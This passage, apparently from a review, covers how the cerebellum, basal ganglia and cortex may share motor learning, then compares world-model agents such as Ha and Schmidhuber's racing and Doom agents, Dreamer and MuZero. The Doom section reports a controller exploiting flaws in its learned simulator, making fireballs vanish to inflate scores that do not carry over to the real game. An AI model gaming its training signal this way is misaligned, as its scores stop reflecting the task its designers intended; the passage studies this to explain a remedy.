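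By waiting longer after the injection, researchers could trace which striatal cells receive the cerebellum's signal. The cells that suppress actions project to the external segment of the globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia. When researchers injected the virus there, it reached many dentate neurons after three steps. The cells that promote actions project to the internal segment, and virus injected there infected few cerebellar neurons in the same time. The cerebellum may therefore act mainly on the suppressing pathway, although Bostan and Strick caution that the negative result needs more study.

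They also looked for a path in the other direction by injecting the virus into the cerebellar cortex of monkeys. After two steps it reached the subthalamic nucleus, a small part of the basal ganglia that excites their output nuclei. Injections into a motor region of the cerebellum infected the motor part of this nucleus, and injections into Crus II, a non-motor region, infected a part associated with cognition. The relay is probably the pontine nuclei in the brainstem, a major source of mossy fibers. If so, the signal enters the cerebellum as part of the input x in the learning rule, not as an error signal.

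Jwair, Coulon and Ruigrok (2017), in *Disynaptic Subthalamic Input to the Posterior Cerebellum in Rat*, looked for the same path in nine rats. They found it, but it led mostly to the cerebellum's midline strip and showed no clear matching of regions. *A disynaptic basal ganglia connection to the inferior olive* describes another route, from the basal ganglia to the source of the climbing fibers. This route could influence the cerebellum's teaching signal.

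### A route to the dopamine neurons

In mice, the cerebellum also connects directly to dopamine neurons. *The Optogenetic Revolution in Cerebellar Investigations* describes how Carta and coworkers used optogenetics to activate fibers from the cerebellar nuclei only where they end in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons. This excited both dopamine neurons and neighboring neurons, and tests in brain slices showed that the cerebellar fibers synapse directly on these cells.

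*Cerebellar control of fear learning via the cerebellar nuclei* reports that mice came to prefer the compartment where they received this stimulation. But the same review also connects the pathway to unpleasant states, so its activity doesn't simply represent reward. When researchers suppressed activity in the route from Crus I to the dentate nucleus in stressed mice, the mice spent less time immobile in swimming and tail-suspension tests, which measure depression-like behavior.

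The evidence from primates differs from one connection to another.

| Connection | Where researchers found it | What remains open in primates |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellar nuclei to striatum, through the thalamus | Monkeys and rodents | Whether it changes learning in the striatum, as it does in mice |
| Subthalamic nucleus to cerebellar cortex | Monkeys and rats | What information it carries |
| Cerebellar nuclei to dopamine neurons | Mice, with earlier evidence from cats | Detailed anatomy and function, although human brain scans suggest that the path exists |
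| Basal ganglia to inferior olive | Rodents | Whether it exists |

### What the connections change

The path from the cerebellum to the striatum is fast and can affect learning. In awake mice, stimulating the cerebellar nuclei changed the activity of about half of the striatal cells examined within 9 milliseconds. Rapid stimulation of the motor cortex normally weakened the striatum's response to the cortex, but strengthened it when researchers stimulated the cerebellar nuclei at the same time. Doya noted that dopamine reportedly has a similar effect. The cerebellum may therefore help determine what the striatum learns, as well as supplying it with information.

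Doya has revised the predictive design to use these paths. The cerebellum would predict the result of an imagined action and send the prediction through the thalamus to the striatum, which would estimate the result's value. The reverse path might carry a command to stop a movement. More speculatively, it might signal that the basal ganglia have withheld the movement, so that the cerebellum can use its world model for imagination. The cerebellum would then not treat the absence of an imagined movement as a prediction error, which would solve part of a problem Doya left open in 1999. The striatum would still need a separate way to avoid learning from imagined outcomes that are worse than expected.

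However, the existence of a connection does not show what signal it carries. The fibers from the cerebellum to the dopamine neurons could carry a prediction of reward, a prediction of the next state or a general alerting signal, and Carta's stimulation results are compatible with all three. A connection also does not determine the learning rule. If the cerebellum helped the critic estimate V(next), the striatum would still learn from the reward prediction error.

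The connections complicate the evidence from patients. In Parkinson's disease, scans show raised metabolism in both the basal ganglia and the cerebellar cortex, and electrical stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus reduces the cerebellar overactivity and improves movement. In rats with a one-sided form of the disease, such stimulation lowered activity by 55% in the subthalamic nucleus and 28% in Purkinje cells, and raised it by 45% in the cerebellar nuclei. Part of a Parkinson's patient's difficulty with a task might therefore come from the cerebellum. Double dissociations are less vulnerable to this objection than single deficits, because if a disturbance in one structure always disabled the other, both groups of patients would fail both tasks.

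### One circuit and many functions

The connections link both motor and non-motor regions of these structures, so they are relevant to Doya's argument that one repeated circuit performs the same computation throughout the cerebellum. Long fibers carry information between areas of the cerebral cortex, but no such fibers connect the regions of the cerebellar cortex, so differences between these regions must come from their links with the rest of the brain.

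Jeremy Schmahmann calls the proposed common operation the universal cerebellar transform. It would keep any behavior accurate and suited to its context. Damage to the cerebellum's motor regions makes movements inaccurate but not weak. Similarly, damage to its cognitive regions makes thought and social behavior erratic without causing the memory loss of dementia. This account fits an experiment in monkeys, in which damage to the lower part of the dentate nucleus, which connects with non-motor areas, impaired working memory and the ability to switch rules but spared manual dexterity. But the same result would follow if the motor and cognitive regions performed different computations.

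It is hard to say what the single operation is. A description broad enough to cover reaching, conversation and emotion, such as "prediction" or "keeping behavior on course", rules out very little. Chris Miall has proposed, more narrowly, that the cerebellum estimates how the present state is about to change. Miall's group found that magnetic stimulation of the cerebellum disturbed both reaching and the use of language in ways that suggest a loss of short-term prediction. It is harder to see how this operation alone would produce the reward signals that Purkinje cells receive, unless the cerebellum also predicts reward.

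The cerebellum may perform a uniform computation other than supervised learning. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* treats the cerebellar circuit as a reinforcement learner and suggests a different division of labor, in which the basal ganglia might break a complex task into simpler ones and the cerebellum might learn to solve these one at a time. Both structures would then learn from reward but work at different levels.

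### The super-learning hypothesis

In *The super-learning hypothesis*, Caligiore, Miall and colleagues (2019) keep Doya's assignment as a description of what each structure mainly does, but argue that the three kinds of learning depend on each other too closely to study separately. They use "super-learning" to mean the gain from several kinds of learning working together, not a new learning rule, and describe three ways this gain could arise.

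One way to combine the three structures is for several teaching signals to change the same connections. For instance, dopamine might drive learning in the striatum and also control how strongly an error changes a connection in the cerebellum. Another way is a pipeline, in which one structure learns from the results of another, as the basal ganglia learn from the cortex's code in Doya's reactive design.

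The third works through shared outputs. Suppose a person has to adapt a familiar movement to a new tool. The basal ganglia might find a rough solution by trial and error, and the movements they select would then give the cerebellum better examples to refine. Each structure has its own teaching signal, but what it learns depends on the movements the other produces.

This explains why the brain might have three learning systems for one skill, and it easily accommodates the direct connections, but it may be too flexible. Two kinds of learning can share connections in one way, form a pipeline in two orders and influence each other's outputs in two directions. With three pairs, there are 15 possible arrangements, and Caligiore and colleagues say that the choice among them may depend on the task and the learner's needs. The hypothesis can be tested only once someone specifies an arrangement, as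 a simulation must.

### Two learners that interfere

In *The interplay between cerebellum and basal ganglia in motor adaptation*, Dmitrii Todorov and coworkers modeled how the two structures jointly control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The basal ganglia select a motor program, and the cerebellum, a small artificial network, adjusts it. The cerebellum learns from the direction and size of each error, and its corrections fade a little after every trial. The basal ganglia learn from whether the latest reach earned more reward than the one before.

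The researchers set the cerebellum's learning rate, its forgetting rate and the movement noise to match an experiment in which healthy people and cerebellar patients adapted to a cursor rotated by up to 20°. They increased the forgetting rate and the noise to reproduce the patients' results.

With larger rotations, the simulated cerebellum failed. A simplified calculation shows why. If the display rotates the visible error by an angle θ and the learner corrects a fraction k of what it sees, the size of the true error after one trial is

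new error = old error × √(1 − 2k cos θ + k²)

With k at 0.3, a 10-centimeter error shrinks to 7.6 centimeters when the rotation is 30°. When the rotation is 90°, the correction is at right angles to the error, so the error grows to 10.4 centimeters. The error starts to grow when the rotation exceeds about 81°. In the full simulation, adaptation worked at 60° and failed above about 80°.

Adding the basal ganglia did not solve the problem and created a new one. After a large rotation or a mirror reversal, the cerebellum's faulty corrections pushed the arm off course whatever program the basal ganglia selected. After a small disturbance, the missing reward made the basal ganglia select a different program on every trial, so the cerebellum's corrections no longer fitted the next movement. The arm eventually reached the target, but when the disturbance ended, it showed almost none of the aftereffect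 (an error in the opposite direction) seen with the cerebellum alone.

The researchers therefore added a component they call a critic, although it has a different function from the critic that estimates value. It compares the improvement the cerebellum predicted with the improvement that occurred. If the two match, it raises the cerebellum's learning rate and adds to the dopamine signal, which stops the basal ganglia from exploring. If they differ, it reduces the cerebellum's learning rate almost to zero and lets the basal ganglia explore.

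With this switch, the simulation reproduced the results of the prism experiment on patients with Parkinson's and Huntington's disease. The researchers slowed reward learning to imitate Parkinson's and weakened the action-suppressing pathway to imitate Huntington's. Like the patients, both versions adapted to shifted vision but not to reversed vision. The researchers had set the cerebellum's parameters using a different experiment, which makes this a better test than fitting a curve. But they designed the switch to overcome the failure with reversed vision, so its success there isn't independent evidence that the brain has one. They also did not identify a brain structure that does the switching. Because the patients received no explicit reward, the researchers assumed that a throw was more rewarding the closer it landed to the target.

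### The same division with different teaching signals

Baladron, Vitay and colleagues (2023), in *The contribution of the basal ganglia and cerebellum to motor learning*, built a model that needs no switch. It controls a robot arm with four joints. Its basal ganglia choose one of 120 ready-made movements, and its cerebellum, a network of 400 randomly connected cells, slightly adjusts the chosen movement.

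This resembles Doya's division of labor, but with different teaching signals. The simulated dopamine signal responds to novelty instead of reward. It is strongest the first time the arm performs a movement, and it links that movement to the place the hand reached. The cerebellum learns without a directed error signal. Small random changes disturb its cells during a movement, and the network strengthens the effect of those changes if the hand ended closer to its goal than on the last similar attempt. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which Doya assigned to the basal ganglia.

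With a high learning rate, the cerebellar network alone could learn to reach two targets but became unstable with eight. The full model learned all eight quickly. Some of this advantage came from training the basal ganglia on random movements before the task began, so that the cerebellum only had to correct a movement that was already nearly right.

The model also reproduced a result from an experiment in which Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer rotated a cursor by 45° and told some people to aim 45° the other way. These people hit the target at once, but over the following trials their reaches drifted away from it. In the model, the instruction changes the goal, so the basal ganglia select a different movement. The cerebellum compares the cursor with the new aiming point, not with the target. These are 45° apart, so it registers a large error even when the cursor is on the target, and it keeps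 correcting a movement that was already successful. When Baladron and colleagues removed the cerebellum from the model, the drift disappeared.

The researchers supplied the strategy by changing the goal themselves, so the model doesn't explain how people find a strategy, which Tsay and colleagues' cerebellar patients were slow to do. It also adapted more slowly than people when it received no instruction. But it offers a specific reason why the two systems need not interfere. In the other model, a correction by the cerebellum can change the reward and so retrain the basal ganglia, whereas in this model the basal ganglia learn which movement leads where, and success at the task does not affect them.

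Other proposals blend the two kinds of learning. Dasgupta, Wörgötter and Manoonpong (2014), in *Neuromodulatory adaptive combination of correlation-based learning in cerebellum and reward-based learning*, had already simulated a combination that adjusts during learning. *Action gradients in the brain* converts reward prediction errors and sensory errors into the same form, the direction in which the action should change, and merges them into one teaching signal. For a movement in one dimension, such a signal could be

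change = a δ(u − ū) + b (d − y)

where a and b are the weights of the two sources. With a reversing prism, the second term points the wrong way, so the sum helps only if the learner reduces b. Blending therefore still requires something to judge which source is reliable.

### Reward in a simulated cortex

Neither movement model includes learning within the cortex. Granato, Cartoni and colleagues (2021), in *A computational model of representation learning in the brain cortex*, studied that part separately. Dopamine reaches the cortex as well as the striatum, more densely at the front of the brain than in the early visual areas. Granato and colleagues propose that it makes some sensory areas learn by trial and error as well as by association. In their simulation, each connection in the upper visual layer changes by

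Δw = λ × (unsupervised change) + (1 − λ) × (reward-driven change)

When λ is 1, the layer learns only the structure of its input, and when λ is 0, it learns only from reward. The reward-driven part has the same form as the actor's rule, with the firing of a visual cell in place of an action.

The network saw 64 images of simple shapes and had to sort them by color, shape or size. It did best with a mixture of unsupervised and reward learning. Too much unsupervised learning left the relevant feature poorly represented. With too much reward learning, the network improved slowly at first and then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The researchers tried five values of λ, but λ doesn't directly measure the balance between the two kinds of learning, because each has its own learning rate and the changes they produce can differ greatly in size.

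The simulation gives a reason the cortex might use reward in learning, but Granato and colleagues tested only its sorting performance and did not compare it with brain recordings. Reward size made no difference to the learning that Li and DiCarlo measured in a high-level visual area, so if the cortex does use reward, it may do so only in certain areas or tasks.

*Implementation of a model of the cortex basal ganglia loop* (Arakawa, 2024) instead trains the cortex to predict which action the whole system will perform, using the actions already performed as correct answers. The basal ganglia learn from reward whether to permit the predicted action. The model learned a task with four cues and two actions, but it needed a penalty for wrong actions because otherwise the basal ganglia would have learned to permit every action.

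### What a successful simulation can show

Together, these models assign the learning rules in several ways.

| Model | Basal ganglia learn from | Cerebellum learns from | Cortex learns from | Human results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todorov and colleagues | Change in reward | Directed error | No learning | Adaptation in healthy people and three groups of patients |
| Baladron and colleagues | Novelty | Whether the aiming error shrank | No learning | Adaptation with and without a strategy |
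| Granato and colleagues | Reward | Not included | Input structure and reward | None |
| Arakawa | Reward | Not included | Actions already performed | None |

The model by Todorov's team gives the basal ganglia and the cerebellum the teaching signals Doya proposed, and it reproduces the behavior of both patients and healthy people. The team also found that this arrangement fails without a switch, a problem that is easy to miss in a verbal theory. But Baladron and colleagues also reproduced gradual adaptation and its aftereffect, using nearly the opposite teaching signal in the cerebellum, so a match with behavior cannot establish which learning rule the brain uses. The same limitation applies to the spiking network of Hoang and colleagues, which learns from an error derived from reward, even though it also reproduces the activity of recorded cells.

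The models differ in what they predict inside the brain. If the first is right, reversing a person's vision should nearly stop learning in the cerebellum, and dopamine should rise when the cerebellum's corrections work, even before the person hits the target. If the second is right, dopamine in the motor part of the striatum should respond when the hand reaches an unfamiliar place, whether or not it was the target, and this response should fade with repetition. The action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues recorded in the tail of the striatum resembles the second model's signal, since it hardly responds to reward and shrinks with practice. However, it depends on which action the mouse takes, while the model's signal is supposed to teach where an action leads.

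## Agents whose parts are trained separately

Engineers can leave one part of an artificial agent untrained while the rest learns, which no one can do with a structure in an animal's brain. The agent in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is a good test case. Its three parts are separate modules, each with its own teaching signal, so it comes close to a pure form of the three-part proposal. Other researchers later rebuilt the agent and changed how its parts learned, which helps show what each part contributed.

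### An agent in three parts

The agent's first task was a car-racing game, seen from above, with a new random track in every run. The agent steers, accelerates and brakes. The track's tiles share 1,000 points equally, and the agent earns a tile's points the first time it visits that tile. It loses 0.1 points per frame, so a car that covers the whole track in 800 frames scores 1,000 − 80, or 920. Solving the game means averaging at least 900 over 100 tracks, which allows very few mistakes.

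| Part | Adjustable connections | Output | Teaching signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 4,348,547 | A code of 32 numbers for each frame | Error in rebuilding the frame |
| Predictor | 422,368 | A forecast of the next code | The next code |
| Controller | 867 | Steering, acceleration and braking | Total reward in a run |

The vision part is an autoencoder. One half, the encoder, compresses a frame of 12,288 numbers into 32, and the other half is trained to rebuild the frame from those 32. The agent uses only the encoder when it drives the car.

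The predictor is a recurrent network whose 256 units carry a memory h from one frame to the next. Because games contain chance events, it gives a probability for each possible next code z instead of a single forecast:

P(z(t+1) | a(t), z(t), h(t))

Here a(t) is the action just taken. The controller is as simple as the designers could make it. It computes each of the three actions as a weighted sum of the 32 numbers in the code and the 256 in the memory, plus a constant:

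a = W [z, h] + b

That takes 3 × 288 weights and 3 constants, or 867 numbers in all.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts in stages. They first recorded 10,000 runs in which the car acted at random, and trained the vision part on the recorded frames. They then converted the frames into codes and trained the predictor on those. Finally, they held both parts fixed and trained the controller in the real game, making it the only part trained on the reward.

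The controller was trained by an evolution strategy, without a critic or a reward prediction error. The strategy created 64 versions of the controller at a time, tested each on 16 tracks, and concentrated the next 64 around the versions with the highest average scores. This kind of search works well for a few thousand parameters but not for millions, so the designers put nearly all of the agent's complexity into the parts that learn without reward, vision and prediction. They noted that these two parts could in principle learn together, but found separate training more practical. Each took less than an hour to train on a single graphics processor.

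### What the racing scores isolate

Ha and Schmidhuber tested two versions of the agent without the predictor, one of which had an extra layer of 40 units in the controller. Three other teams changed the training. Corentin Tallec and coworkers rebuilt the agent and left the predictor's connections at their random starting values. Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, kept the architecture but evolved all three parts together, using only reward. For comparison, they also evolved only the controller, leaving vision and memory random. Chang and Futagami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing*, also left vision and memory random, but their vision network turned each frame into 512 numbers instead of 32.

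| Vision | Memory | What reward trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by rebuilding frames | Trained to predict | Controller | 906 ± 21 |
| Learned by rebuilding frames | None | Controller | 632 ± 251 |
| Learned by rebuilding frames | None | Controller with extra layer | 788 ± 141 |
| Learned by rebuilding frames (Tallec's version) | Trained to predict | Controller | 860 ± 120 |
| Learned by rebuilding frames (Tallec's version) | Random | Controller | 870 ± 120 |
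| Evolved | Evolved | All three parts | 903 ± 72 |
| Random, 32 numbers | Random | Controller | Below 200 during training |
| Random, 512 numbers | None | Controller | 864 ± 79 |
| Random, 512 numbers | Random | Controller | 902 ± 21 |

The figure after ± measures how much the scores varied from run to run, not how much the average would change if the team retrained the agent from scratch.

Without its predictor, the original agent scored 274 points lower and began to wobble and miss sharp corners. This is weaker evidence for a learned world model than it seems, because the change removed the forecasts, the memory of earlier frames and most of the controller, which shrank from 867 adjustable numbers to 99. The version with the extra layer tests the effect of the smaller controller. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports that this version's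 controller had 1,443 adjustable numbers, more than the full agent's. It recovered 156 of the lost points, so the other 118 must come from memory, prediction or both.

Tallec's team separated the effect of memory from that of learned prediction by comparing a trained recurrent network with one whose connections were left random. The random network can't forecast anything, but its activity still depends on earlier frames, so a controller can learn to read the car's speed from it, which a single frame doesn't show. The random version scored as well as the trained one, so in this game the predictor seems to have helped mainly by providing memory. However, the team's best trained agent scored below the original's 906, which they attributed to a less thorough search for the controller. Learned prediction may add a small benefit that their version was not good enough to show.

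Risi and Stanley tested whether the parts need separate training. They started with 200 random agents, made small random changes to one part at a time, and kept the agents that drove best. They did not reward agents for rebuilding a frame or predicting the next one. The best agent scored 888 after 1,000 generations and 903 after 200 more with smaller changes, practically the same as the original agent with separately trained parts.

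The functions were still recognizable. Risi and Stanley froze the evolved encoder and trained a new decoder on its codes. The decoder could reconstruct the track from these codes, but not from those of a random first-generation encoder. The memory's activity changed most near corners, where looking ahead matters most. These results support Sutton's view that perception and policy remain identifiable after end-to-end training, and count against the idea that each function needs its own teaching signal.

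By a rough count from the published settings, the joint search took about 0.3 million drives, while the original search for the controller alone took about 1.8 million. The joint result shows that a simple search can train more than a million connections in this game. The comparison doesn't establish that joint training is more efficient, because the two teams used different search methods and neither tried to minimize the number of drives.

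Chang and Futagami's result shows that the agent need not learn to see, even though the earlier controller with random vision and memory failed. Without any memory, their random network did better than the original agent's learned vision. The most likely reason is that it had more features. Thirty-two random features may all miss the edge of the road, but among 512 some will probably respond to it, and the controller can learn from reward which ones to use. Chang and Futagami also changed the filters and the search method, so the extra features may not be the whole explanation.

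Car racing therefore does not require learned vision, learned prediction or training in stages. Memory is the most likely to be necessary, because no version without it reached a score of 900.

### A controller that trained inside the model

In a second game, based on the shooter *Doom*, the agent dodges fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber again began with 10,000 random runs, but this time the predictor also learned to forecast whether the agent would die in the next frame.

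With that addition, the predictor could replace the game. It drew the next code at random from its forecast, treated that code as the new observation, and repeated this after each of the controller's actions until it predicted a death. The controller trained entirely in this imitation and played the real game only in testing. Unlike in car racing, the predictor had to be trained, because a random network would not produce anything resembling the game.

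The controller soon learned to exploit errors in the predictor. It moved so that the imaginary monsters never fired during some runs, or so that a fireball vanished as it formed. No such moves exist in the real game. Doya had warned that practice inside a faulty model could go wrong. The predictor had learned only from random play, so its forecasts were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reaches, and a search for high scores favors any error that makes survival easier. The controller also received the predictor's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find actions that pushed the predictor into a faulty state.

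Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imitation more random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how the predictor draws from its forecast. If the forecast gives several kinds of outcome the probabilities pₖ, the usual method changes them to

pₖ(new) = pₖ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Suppose the predictor gives a fireball a 10% chance of forming. At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 10%, and at 1.15 it rises to about 13%. At 0.1 it falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion, so the fireball effectively never appears. The table gives the results for controllers trained at five temperatures.

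| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect in the simulated game but did slightly worse in the real game than a random agent, which survived 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and controllers that could survive it did better in the real game. At 1.30, the simulated game was so unpredictable that the controller learned less, although its scores in the real game varied much less.

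Randomness helps because a trick that depends on one precise error stops working when the model's response varies, but it doesn't correct the model. Scores inside the model also couldn't be used to choose the best temperature, because the controllers that scored highest there performed worst in the real game. The researchers could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing the controllers in the real game, so training inside a model reduces the need for real experience but doesn't remove it.

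The learned model gives the controller a place to practice, but the game can be played without one. Chang and Futagami used the same random vision and memory as in car racing, trained only a new controller in the real game, and averaged 922 steps with the memory and 832 without it.

### When joint training fails

*Deep Innovation Protection* (Risi and Stanley, 2020) found that the plain version of the pair's earlier joint method never solved *Doom*, and traced the problem to the links between the parts. If a change to the vision part makes it track moving fireballs, the agent will probably play worse at first, because the controller has adapted to the vision part's old output. The search will then discard a change that could have been valuable later.

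They gave the controller time to adapt. Each agent has an age, which rises by one every generation and returns to zero whenever its vision or memory changes. The search favors high reward and low age, so an agent with new vision can stay in the population for a while with a mediocre score. With this change, joint evolution reached an average of 824 ± 492 steps. Resetting the age after changes to the controller instead worked less well, which supports the idea that parts need time to adapt when their inputs change.

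Staged training avoids this problem by fixing the code before the controller starts to learn. The size of this advantage depends on the search method. Evolution changes connections at random, whereas end-to-end training uses gradients to adjust the vision and the controller together. The failure of plain evolution in *Doom* is therefore weak evidence against joint training in general.

The evolved agents also developed some foresight. Their memory activity changed when a fireball was on course to hit them, but not for fireballs in general. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) encouraged this effect by limiting how often an agent could observe its real environment during reinforcement learning. To act well between observations, the agent had to fill in the missing ones, and it developed a useful world model even though its training did not reward accurate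 prediction.

### The cost of freezing a representation

None of these comparisons changes only the training schedule while keeping the agent and learning method fixed. An experiment in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) comes closer. *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) first reported it. The agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the layout is new on every attempt. The agent encodes the grid, simulates a few steps ahead with its world model, and picks the first step of the most promising path.

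In the joint version, a single training objective shaped the code from the start:

L = L(value) + L(next state) + L(reward) + L(ending)

Each term measures the error in one kind of prediction. In the staged version, the agent spent its first million steps acting at random while only the encoder and the world model learned. Zhao then froze both and trained the value function on the encoder's output. Both versions had the same architecture, and the results come from 20 training runs of each.

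The staged agents learned later and performed worse than the joint agents, even on layouts like those in training. Zhao gave them an extra million steps to make up for the late start, but they still did worse on new layouts, which Zhao had turned by 90 degrees and filled with varying amounts of lava.

Zhao's explanation is that the value function couldn't adapt the code to its own task. One observation supports this. Without the value error, the code became less useful for choosing actions, but the other predictions were no less accurate. A world model can therefore predict well and still provide a poor code for decisions.

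The experiment doesn't isolate that cause completely, because the frozen parts had also been trained only on random behavior. About 35% of the cells between the two edges contained lava in training, so an agent that walked straight across without looking would survive roughly 0.65⁶, or 8%, of the time. The encoder and the world model were therefore trained on relatively few successful crossings. A version that kept training both on new data, but blocked the value error from reaching the encoder, would separate the two explanations. Zhao limits the conclusion to this setting and does not reject staged training in general.

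### Where random experience runs out

Both games used by Ha and Schmidhuber suit staged training unusually well. A car that swerves at random still encounters road, grass and corners, and an agent that moves at random in *Doom* still encounters fireballs. In a game where the agent must find a key to enter the next room, random play might never reach that room, so a vision part and a predictor trained on the resulting data would not learn to represent or predict it.

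For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent acts, records what happens, retrains its model, improves its controller inside the model, and repeats. The later Dreamer agents also keep updating the model as they learn. But the controller then has to adapt to a code that keeps changing, which is the problem Risi and Stanley met in *Doom*. An agent benefits less from freezing its parts early when it has more to discover as it learns.

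Some of these results could also reverse on harder tasks, with trained parts doing better than untrained ones. Ha and Schmidhuber's vision part reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in *Doom* but lost the road tiles that earn the agent points in car racing. The agent managed anyway because it could follow the road without seeing individual tiles. A robot threading a needle would need to see the needle's eye, and 512 random features probably wouldn't be enough for that either. Random memory is enough to estimate a car's speed, but it may not help an agent that has to work out the consequences of a choice many steps ahead. If an agent can master a game with untrained vision and memory, the game is too easy to show how much training them would help.

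These experiments also don't test whether one world model can serve many goals. The tracks, fireballs and lava changed from run to run, but each trained agent had only one kind of goal.

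## Which learning signal should shape the representation

Ha and Schmidhuber trained vision and prediction on separate objectives and froze both before the controller began to learn. Most later agents with a world model merge these two of Doya's modules by training the encoder and the predictor together and updating them as the agent plays, but keep the actor and the critic separate from them. Several kinds of error can then change the same encoder, so designers have to decide which of them should.

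### How a Dreamer agent learns

Dreamer is the best-known family of such agents. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes its second version, DreamerV2, which learned to play 55 Atari video games from the screen image.

An encoder turns each image into a code z, which consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. A recurrent network carries a memory h from one step to the next:

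h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))

Here a is the action, and h and z together make up the agent's estimate of the state. From h alone, before the new image arrives, the model predicts the new code. From h and z, it rebuilds the image and predicts the reward and whether the game has ended. A single objective adds up the errors:

L = L(image) + L(reward) + L(ending) + β L(code)

The number β, which was 0.1 for Atari, sets the weight of the last term. That term measures the mismatch between the probabilities q that the encoder assigns after seeing the image and the probabilities p that the model predicted without it:

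L(code) = Σ q ln(q/p)

If a variable has two possible values and the image makes one of them 90% likely, the mismatch is 0.37 when the model had predicted 50% for that value. It is 0.04 when the model had predicted 80%.

Training can reduce this mismatch by improving the prediction or by making the code easier to predict. Making the code easier to predict is risky, because a code that never changes is perfectly predictable but useless. DreamerV2 therefore puts 80% of the weight on improving the prediction and 20% on making the code easier to predict. It also trains the code to reconstruct the image, which helps keep the code informative.

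The actor and critic learn only from imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from a state in recorded play and runs for 15 steps. At each step, the actor chooses an action and the model predicts the next code and reward. Because the model doesn't have to generate images, one graphics processor can run 2,500 sequences at once. While learning one game, the actor practiced on 468 billion imagined states, roughly 10,000 times the number of real inputs.

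The critic learns to match a target V that blends its own estimate v of the next state with the rest of the imagined sequence:

V(t) = r(t) + γ[(1 − λ) v(t+1) + λV(t+1)]

Suppose γ is 1, the step brings no reward, the critic values the next state at 2, and the target for that next state is 4. With λ at 0.95, as in DreamerV2, the target for the current state is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 4, or 3.9. If the critic values the current state at 3, the target is 0.9 higher, so the actor makes its chosen action more likely.

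The world model stays fixed during this practice, so errors in value and in the choice of action don't affect the representation. Reward can shape the representation only through the error in predicting reward.

### A model of reward alone

The game-playing agent MuZero has a narrower world model. As Burchi and Timofte (2024) explain in *MuDreamer*, it encodes the current observation, imagines several steps ahead, and learns from its errors at every step in predicting three quantities:

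L = Σ [L(reward) + L(value) + L(policy)]

The target for the policy comes from a tree search, in which the agent uses its model to try many sequences of actions before it moves. The search may find better actions than the policy network would choose alone, and the network learns to copy them.

This objective doesn't require the code to describe the image. If two screens differ only in the color of the sky and lead to the same rewards, values and actions, MuZero can give them the same code. That saves capacity, but if a new goal depended on the sky's color, the agent would have to learn to encode it.

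MuZero reached superhuman performance in chess, shogi and Go. On Atari, the original version used 20 billion frames and about 80 days of computing, compared with 200 million frames and 10 days for DreamerV2. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) compares the next version, DreamerV3, with MuZero at 200 million frames. DreamerV3 did better overall, but the results varied widely by game. MuZero scored more than five times as much as DreamerV3 in *Beam Rider*, while DreamerV3 scored about 90 times as much as MuZero in *Chopper Command*. These scores can't isolate the effect of the representation because the agents differ in too many other ways. For example, MuZero searches before each move, while Dreamer's actor responds immediately.

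### Blocking one signal at a time

In a more direct test, Hafner and colleagues changed only which errors could shape DreamerV2's representation. They blocked image errors from reaching it in one version and reward errors in another. The predictor whose errors were blocked still learned, so an agent with blocked reward errors could still predict and pursue rewards, but it had to use a representation formed without those errors.

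The table gives the results for 55 games. In the median column, 0 is the level of random play and 1 is that of a professional gamer. The last column is the average over all games, with the human world record as 1 and any higher score capped at 1. The counts compare each version with the full agent, and a tie means a difference of less than 5%.

| Signal blocked | Games better | Games worse | Ties | Median score | Average relative to record |
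|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The agent played little better than at random without the image signal, but about as well as before when only the reward signal was removed. Removing the reward signal did lower the average score relative to the gamer from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games in which the gamer did badly dominate that average. If the reward signal made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would occur by chance about a third of the time.

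This is strong evidence that DreamerV2 needs the image signal, but weaker evidence about reward in general. With the image signal blocked, the code could learn only from errors in predicting rewards, endings and the code itself. Many games give rewards rarely. Errors in value arise at every step, but in this design they never reached the code. Rainbow, an agent without a world model, does train its visual layers on errors in predicted value, and its median score on the same games was 1.47. Reward can therefore shape a useful code, although predicting the immediate reward was not enough in DreamerV2.

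The matching test on DreamerV3 partly addresses this gap, because its task signals included errors in value as well as reward. Hafner and colleagues blocked either these signals or the reconstruction signal on 14 varied tasks, and again found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. They suggest that future versions could therefore learn much of their representation from recordings without rewards.

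DreamerV2 did worse than agents without a world model in the Atari game *Video Pinball*, seemingly because the ball takes up only one of the image's 4,096 pixels and so hardly affects the reconstruction error. This weakness isn't inherent in reconstruction, since DreamerV3 scored 940,631 in the same game, above MuZero's 775,304. One likely reason for the improvement is that DreamerV3 stops simplifying the code once the mismatch is small, a change its designers made partly to preserve fine details in games where individual pixels matter.

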